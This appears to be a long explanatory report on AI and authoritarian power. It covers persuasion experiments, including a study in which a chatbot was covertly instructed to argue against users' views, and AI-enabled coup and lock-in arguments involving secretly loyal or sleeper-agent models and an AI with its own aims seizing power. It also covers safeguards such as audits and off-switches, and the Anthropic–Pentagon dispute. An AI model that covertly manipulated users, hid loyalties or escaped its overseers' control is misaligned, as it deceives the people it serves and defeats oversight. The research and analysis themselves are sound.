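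The community a model serves is not a reliable guide to its politics. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models that developers had adapted from the same original for different languages. When asked in Russian, the model for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian stories about the war, and the one for Russian users rejected them most firmly.

### AI against debate champions

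In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled people at changing minds. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

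The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Most later returned for another round after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
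|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

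In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the fourth experiment made another donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

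### Eight weeks of covert argument

People seldom agree to a long political conversation with a stranger outside a paid study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla therefore tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks.

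The researchers then randomly divided the voters into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. It was told to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 also used it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

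The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, though a scale combining three questions showed a very small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points, but that figure counts people who changed sides and can't be compared with the points in the table above. The average movement was about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12 per cent of the scale's length, which is very close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

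Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it. But people whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to raise it were no more persuaded than others, so more frequent mentions might not have helped much. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group.

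The survey's timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. They dropped a planned follow-up because the covert effect was small, so nobody knows how long the 21-point change lasted. In a smaller test, a chatbot praised social media to people paid to discuss it, and about 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later.

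The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company secretly trying to persuade its users would risk losing them, and that outside auditors could detect this by comparing the chatbot's answers over time.

### If the state controlled every chatbot

Those two risks matter much less to a government that licenses every chatbot and blocks the foreign ones, because users have no alternative and the government can forbid the audits. The government could also persuade people openly. Its schools could assign a 15-minute session of open persuasion as homework, which a company can't require of its customers.

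Blocking other sources might also make the effects last longer. After their conversations with the AI, participants in both experiments could read and discuss whatever they liked. Some probably forgot what the AI had told them, and others may have heard the opposing case. The studies cannot separate these causes of fading, but censorship would reduce only the second. The AI's tendency to make false claims would also be less of a handicap, because people would have fewer ways to check them.

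The two experiments also did not test omission, which is a large part of what censored Chinese models do. A student who asks about 1989 and learns nothing of the Tiananmen massacre has not changed an opinion, so a survey that measures changes in opinion would miss the effect.

There are also reasons to expect state chatbots to be less persuasive. People who know that the state controls a chatbot may discount its answers, and Velez and colleagues cite research in which language models were less persuasive when people thought they were biased. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic because few Americans have firm views on it. Someone with a firm view, such as a builder whose employer owes him six months' wages, would be harder to persuade. And where schools, newspapers and television already give the official line, one more source may add little.

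Repeating the experiment in such a country would not easily settle this, because researchers could hardly tell from a survey whether people had been persuaded or were misstating their views under social pressure, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

### Flooding, distraction and intimidation

A ruler may not need to persuade anyone, since posts that change the subject can hide anger without reducing it. In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to study the posts that the Chinese government fabricates on domestic social media, which they estimated at about 448 million a year. The people writing the posts mostly avoided argument and controversial subjects. They praised China and the Communist Party's revolutionary history, often in bursts, apparently to distract readers when trouble was likely.

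The work has become more automated since then, but it still takes many people. Ohlberg describes competing companies that sell monitoring and commenting services to courts, hospitals, tax offices and other public bodies. A central directive of 2016 had made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism. One product, called Army Dog, gives human commenters tasks and talking points and tracks what they post. Another product's main features monitor staff, simplify their tasks and evaluate their performance, much like the phones used to check on grid workers.

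Language models seem better suited to flooding platforms with posts than to covert persuasion. A flood needs volume and variety, but nobody has to read the posts attentively. Varied wording also makes it harder for a platform to remove them all as copies. The persuasion experiments are of little use for judging this tactic, because a flood could bury every report of a march without changing anyone's opinion of the government. Chinese bot networks have already tried to drown out news of protests on Western platforms, and Ohlberg warns that even simple bot networks can get a post removed by reporting it many times.

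Intimidation takes fewer messages but better information about the target. A profile that helps a model write a tailored argument could also help it write a threat that mentions the target's sister. Public accounts of the GoLaxy papers do not describe such threats, but Chinese networks have harassed individual dissidents abroad. A dissident who stops posting because of harassment may dislike the government more than before.

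## The argument that AI could make tyranny easy to seize and hard to end

The police systems in Xinjiang and Moscow and the propaganda campaigns still need many people to visit flagged households, stop passengers and run fake accounts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that much more capable AI could remove this need and let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Others, including the economist Bryan Caplan, the philosopher Toby Ord and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, have considered whether a tyranny with the right technology might never fall.

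Combined, their arguments go roughly like this:

1. Rulers need many people's cooperation, and those people can refuse.
2. AI could do those people's work, including soldiers' work.
3. A few people could make the AI loyal to themselves, or be the only ones with access to the best AI.
4. Those few could therefore seize power with little human support.
5. AI could then block the ways in which tyrannies have usually ended.

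It is possible to accept the first four steps and still doubt the fifth, which is about what happens over centuries.

### Soldiers who refused

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The plotters wanted to storm the building, but officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to attack it, and some army commanders held their troops back. The coup had collapsed by 21 August, and the Soviet Union broke up before the end of the year.

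Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in without him. An article in The New York Review of Books, written the month after the Moscow coup, attributes the different outcomes to Deng Xiaoping, who sided with the hardliners and had just enough authority to overcome the divisions in the military.

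Soldiers may refuse an order because they think it is wrong or because they expect the coup to fail. The second reason lets refusal spread, much as protest does in Kuran's theory, because every unit that holds back makes failure more likely. Officials can refuse too. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the American Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The third in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped force Nixon out within a year.

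This check often fails. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But even these plotters had to win over enough soldiers beforehand and keep them content afterwards, so the first step of the argument seems sound.

### How much of the work AI can do in late 2026

Davidson and colleagues discuss AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. In April 2025, they said this was far beyond the systems of the time. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such an AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

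Office work has moved quickly in that direction. By late 2026, AI agents can often do a full day of a skilled programmer's work unaided, and AI writes most new code at the leading AI companies. Much of a ministry's work, such as reading files, drafting letters and checking forms, is no harder than programming. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns checked for mistakes and leave supporters alone, with no clerk involved who could object or tell a journalist.

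However, no government is known to have replaced a whole ministry in this way. The measured effects on enforcers are also small so far. For example, hiring fell slightly at Chinese police forces that bought face recognition.

The automation of physical force is further behind. Some drones can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after losing contact with the operator, but people still load, launch and repair them. No army has robots that could search a block of flats, guard a prison or hold a city square for a month. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they accept that robots will need significant technical progress before they can do such work.

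They also argue that a coup would not require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out of the way. This reply is good only up to a point, because those other forces were people who decided not to intervene. A small machine army would still depend on what human soldiers did. The new ruler would also need power stations, hospitals and food deliveries to keep working, so a general strike would be as serious a threat in 2026 as it was in 1991. The second step of the argument therefore holds for a growing share of desk work but not yet for soldiers, police or most manual workers.

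### Loyal to whom?

The simplest way for a leader to get loyal AI is to demand it. A president who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want military systems to follow presidential orders. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, developers train such a system to obey both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority, so it obeys illegal orders in some circumstances. A war would make it easier to leave this unresolved, because anyone who wanted more time to test the system would seem to be helping the enemy.

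An AI system could also be secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command while behaving well in every test. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and a system secretly loyal to a chief executive could pass this loyalty on to its successors. Researchers have already trained demonstration models, called sleeper agents, whose hidden behaviour survived later safety training. But Davidson and colleagues describe the deception in such models as basic and easy to discover, and in 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

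Finally, a small group could use AI to seize power without making it specially loyal to them, if only they had access to it. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research and as governments take control for security reasons. They note that by April 2025 only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever held the top score on a well-known test of scientific knowledge. Since then, the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 has shown that more than one company can still build strong models, but the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI were improving itself quickly.

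All three routes assume that somebody can control the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* objects that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. The commenter argues that this would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take over instead. Davidson and colleagues largely accept this but reply that such a coup could still succeed until the AI turned on the person who ordered it. This risk should deter careful plotters, but less careful ones might still attempt a coup.

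If one copy of a model in an AI army obeyed an unlawful order, the others probably would too, and no unit would hold back and make the rest hesitate, as one might in a human army. But if developers had trained the model well enough to refuse, the whole force might refuse at once.

### How tyrannies have ended

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is about totalitarian rule that no revolt, succession or outside pressure can end, and that lasts for many thousands of years or for ever. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, treats such an outcome as a catastrophe comparable to human extinction, because civilisation would survive but be "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

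No government has come close. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Some rulers have wanted to rule for longer. Kim Il Sung paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

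80,000 Hours lists three things that have brought down totalitarian governments. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Resistance at home can weaken a government or overthrow it. When a dictator dies, the successor may relax the system or lose control of it. The worry is that AI could protect a government from all three by giving it an overwhelming military lead, detecting opponents before they can organise, and pursuing the dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

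Detection has advanced the most. According to an article reposted by Annabaa (2020), Ord described in 2020 a world in which a government records and analyses everything people say, and thought this might become possible within 100 years. Speech recognition and language models can already do most of the analysis. Putting a microphone near everyone and acting on the results is harder, as the officials in Xinjiang discovered.

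Caplan thinks succession matters most. In a 2005 summary of his argument for Econlib, he writes that a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind freer rivals, but that this exposure weakens their faith in the system. After Mao's death, Deng let people in China return to relatively normal lives. A discussion in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that successors may also be milder because a ruthless dictator removes everyone ruthless enough to be a rival. North Korea may be an exception because power passes within a family that can train its own heirs.

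Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) how machines might avoid the problem. A computer can store a set of goals in many places and correct copying errors almost perfectly. Keeping an AI system to those goals is harder, because it has to keep learning, and what it learns might change them. Their remedies include restarting an untouched copy of the original system for important decisions, and having many systems judge a question separately and then vote. If each of 11 systems has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted from the original goals, and they drift independently, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 1 in 3,400. But voting does not help if they all learn the same misleading lesson from the same event.

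The paper's premises are demanding. It assumes that AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as any human, and that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It argues only that lasting control would be feasible, not that it is likely. An earlier case for the same idea, on the blog Cold Takes, was weaker. The blog's own follow-up, *Weak point in most important century*, calls that case "pretty hand-wavy".

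A permanent ruler might not be totalitarian. Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler who already had obedient machines would have less reason to control what everyone believed, and might settle for authoritarian rule. The ruler would also have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or alive. Davidson and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments that don't rely on taxes often become less accountable to their citizens.

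### What the ruler would still depend on

AI needs data centres, electricity, replacement chips and people who can repair all of it. No country makes advanced chips entirely by itself, and most are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Foreign governments could cut off the supply, and engineers could strike or sabotage the equipment. A defender of the argument can reply that chips last for several years, which might be long enough to crush the opposition, and that robots could eventually run the factories. Until then, a ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would depend more on engineers.

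Rival states would also have AI. 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist any attempt at permanent domination because it would be bad for all of them, which is one reason it thinks such an attempt is unlikely to succeed. *David Althaus's Shortform* identifies this as a possible point of disagreement. North Korea gives some reason for doubt, because its neighbours have lived with its government for almost eighty years rather than risk a war to remove it. Rivals seem more likely to stop a tyrant from ruling the world than from ruling one large country indefinitely, which 80,000 Hours lists as a possible outcome.

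A world government would remove the rivals, and Caplan considers moves toward one the main political danger. He worries that people might accept it out of fear of some other catastrophe. His concern complicates a suggestion by 80,000 Hours that shared international institutions might monitor advanced AI to keep it away from dictators. 80,000 Hours admits that it does not know how to weigh the two risks.

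Obedient systems might also mislead the ruler, as Farrell, Newman and Wallace warned. This would certainly lead to bad decisions, but it is less clear whether it would bring the ruler down. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, a very repressive but ignorant ruler survives by always calling out the security forces. Machine forces could make that policy cheaper. Ignorance would be more dangerous in foreign affairs, where a ruler who believed flattering reports about the army might start a war and lose it.

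Succession is also hard to automate. If the AI obeys whoever holds a certain office or password, the dictator's heirs will fight over it. If it obeys only the dead dictator's instructions, it will have to apply them to situations the dictator never imagined, and nobody will have the authority to correct it. The dictator would also have to trust the system not to take over before the dictator dies. Rulers have often been reluctant to name even a human successor, because a successor can become a rival.

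### How likely is it?

80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent.

With guesses of 50, 50 and 20 per cent, the result would be 5 per cent. With 10, 10 and 1 per cent, it would be 1 in 10,000. It is hard to think of evidence that would rule out either set, and 80,000 Hours says it is quite unsure of all three numbers. Its own estimate seems to have risen about a hundredfold, since Althaus, responding to what was probably an earlier version, quotes a figure of about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks a totalitarian government is considerably more likely than that to control some significant part of humanity's future.

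80,000 Hours also quotes Caplan's higher estimate, a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, this is about 0.5 per cent a century, which is close to 80,000 Hours' figure. But the two measure different things, so the agreement means little.

Caplan's estimate depends mostly on whether a world government forms. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government. He made the estimate in 2008, long before today's AI, and called it guesswork. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that readers who feared for their own future because of the chapter were taking him too seriously.

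None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup, which could happen without leading to permanent rule. Davidson and colleagues call that risk "alarmingly high" but give no number. The published percentages are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter, and they can't establish whether the danger is closer to one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

### Safeguards, and AI that can refuse

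Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, hidden loyalties or attempts to bypass a company's security. This would restore some of the protection that human refusal gives now. Companies could also write limits into government contracts, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a complete ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

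One proposal for finding hidden loyalties in a model is to have outsiders audit its internals, its training data and the code that produced it. Separate teams would handle different stages of development, so that nobody could tamper with the whole process alone. After training, the company would store a digital fingerprint of the model in several places. Any later change to the model would change its fingerprint, which would expose the alteration. The audits matter more, because a fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

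They also want several institutions to share access and control. Legislators from all the main parties, auditors and many employees would know what the most capable systems could do, and could use many of them. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and a large group of autonomous weapons would act only with several people's approval. Military abilities are too dangerous to share widely, so several public bodies would oversee the small group allowed to use them.

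A leader determined to seize power could try to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful people have reason to defend the rules because they cannot know who would win if the rules were gone. This is plausible in a country with courts and opposition parties. But the safeguards are designed for democracies, and it is difficult to see who would carry out the audits in China or Russia.

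The most uncomfortable objection is that an AI able to refuse its rulers is itself dangerous. It might refuse a lawful order in a real emergency, or an enemy might trick it into thinking the order was illegal. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that AI may lack the context to judge, and they can't say who should settle unclear cases. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it gains power over the government without any mandate from voters.

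They also suggest that AI should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Real attempts are so rare that most alerts would probably be false, just as most flags in a search for dissidents are. Some would be about officials who were only planning an exercise.

Part of the answer may be to separate refusing from resisting. A soldier who will not fire on a crowd is much less dangerous to a government than one who arrests the general. Similarly, an AI could refuse to act but still let people switch it off. Davidson and colleagues propose off-switches for autonomous weapons that would work even if the AI misbehaved. An off-switch limits the harm from a mistaken refusal, but a tyrant could also use it to shut the system down, retrain it to obey and switch it on again. To prevent this, any retraining would need approval from several people who do not answer to the ruler and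 are willing to refuse.

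## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier refuses mass surveillance

In early 2026 the Pentagon tested one of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend, contractual limits on what a government may do with a company's AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to national security, and the two have been in court since.

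### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records as undisputed that the military could already use Claude for many tasks, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

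In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The following January the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into all its AI contracts. They had 180 days to do so, according to the legal research group LawAI.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as dangerous, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to get it without the restrictions. That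 law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each exception. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and wrote that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thought they might one day be critical for national defence, but AI was not yet reliable enough to control them. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

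At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. No American company had received the label before. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

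### What agencies may do with data they buy

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But a promise to stay within the law may not prevent mass surveillance, because a good deal of it may be lawful in the United States. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, explain why in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). The brief supports Anthropic, but many of its examples come from the government's own documents.

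The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, so officials usually need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection did not cover some records that people had shared with a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it made an exception, requiring a warrant for seven days of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, regards *Carpenter* as a narrow decision that does not cover data the agency buys.

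Acts of Congress leave a similar gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what agencies can demand from companies that carry or store people's messages. It does not mention data brokers, which collect records from apps, websites and credit bureaus and sell them to anyone who pays. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not explicitly regulate such purchases either. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets officials collect "publicly available" information about Americans when they reasonably believe a department function requires it, and counts anything for sale as publicly available.

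An agency that would need a warrant to get someone's location from a phone company can buy it from a data broker. The Defense Intelligence Agency has admitted buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Military customers also bought data that the company X-Mode had gathered through other firms' apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app. Other parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

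Agencies can also search data they already hold. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They target nearly 300,000 people and groups and collect hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages from Americans in touch with those targets. They keep the Americans' messages for years, and analysts can search them without a warrant.

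A court might still stop the government from building a file on every American. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Carpenter*, in part, that location records let officials compile a detailed picture of a person's life with almost no effort, and a later court could apply the same reasoning to data from brokers. But somebody would have to bring the case, and people rarely learn that an agency has searched their data. The government's own lawyers also decide in secret what counts as lawful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they approved a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public did not see their reasoning for years. Glasius classed the NSA's data collection as an authoritarian practice because of this kind of secrecy.

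### What a language model adds

The data an agency buys is often hard to use. A file of phone movements may contain no names, and the agency's other information about the same people may be spread across browsing records, licence-plate sightings and social media posts, all in different formats.

An analyst can connect separate records about a person. If a phone is at one address at night and at a school on weekdays, property records and the school's staff page may give its owner's name. The analyst can then look for that person's posts, work out whom they meet, and notice that their phone was at a demonstration in March. Older software could do some of this with data organized in tables, but a language model can also read the posts and write the summary.

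Suppose this takes an analyst one hour per person. The United States has about 270 million adults, so producing a file on each of them in a year would take 135,000 analysts working 2,000 hours each. That is about 50% more than the full-time staff of the Stasi. If a language model could do it for 50 cents a person, the total would be 135 million dollars, less than the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. The exact price hardly matters. Until recently, the labour required protected Americans from this sort of surveillance at least as well as the law did.

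Such files would contain many mistakes. If the model confused one person in a hundred with somebody else, 2.7 million files would be wrong. American police have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken face recognition matches. Amodei also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Some agencies already do a limited version of this without Claude. Border officials use a program that analyses drivers' journeys and flags "suspicious" ones for agents to stop, somewhat as the police platform in Xinjiang flagged people for visits. Anthropic's exception would not have covered everything the civil liberties groups worry about. They cite reporting that the company did not object to Claude being used on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include Americans' messages. The exception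 also left foreigners unprotected, since Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August, almost entirely in the company's favour. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign technology.

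The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated the First Amendment, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She also thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because it kept negotiating in March and later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

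Lin blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not decide whether mass surveillance would be lawful, and did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, notes that the department could still lawfully end the relationship.

### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read this law to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic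 does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic has no remote off-switch for Claude, but this did not settle the matter for the majority, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the judges cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. In a milder example from the California case, the country's public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

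Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao had also called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Rao treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon decide whom to trust, while Lin treated it as a reason not to single out Anthropic, since every supplier's model is equally opaque.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, so she thought the term covered only deceptive and subversive conduct, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

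The two courts were mostly interpreting different laws, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of hers. They disagreed more directly about why the government had acted. The Washington majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic rejected the term, which supports the majority's view. But Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons its risk had grown, and Hegseth's order accused the company of "arrogance", which supports Lin's. Lin was also judging broader measures, including a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which is hard to explain as a way to protect military software.

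On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

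### Who should decide

The Pentagon's central argument is that it is undemocratic for a company to make rules for the country's armed forces by contractually banning uses of AI that Congress has not banned. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary, but they did not elect Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

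A commander might also reasonably not want to depend on a supplier's opinion during a raid, even if the supplier turns out to have no objection. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

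Anthropic replies that "lawful" means little where legislators have not yet considered the technology. An elected government can also use surveillance against the people who might vote it out, so its mandate is a weaker argument for watching citizens than for choosing military targets. This seems right to me about surveillance, but it supports a new law better than a private veto. A company's limits apply only to its own product, and the company can drop them whenever it likes. Another company could use the same leverage to protect its profits or a politician it favours.

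The argument over who decides military policy does not by itself justify the designation. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. By also imposing the designation, the Pentagon made refusal much more expensive for Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That sum is many times the value of the contract. The losses can also extend beyond military work, since lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely.

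### Refusing when competitors accept

A few hours after Hegseth cut Anthropic off, he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude. The blog essay *All Lawful Use* reports that Altman said he had received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Observers suspected that these were weaker than Anthropic's terms, because Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic the same guarantees. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge of a rival, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo. The strength of such guarantees depends on their wording, because a clause that forbids only unlawful surveillance adds nothing to a contract that already limits use to lawful purposes.

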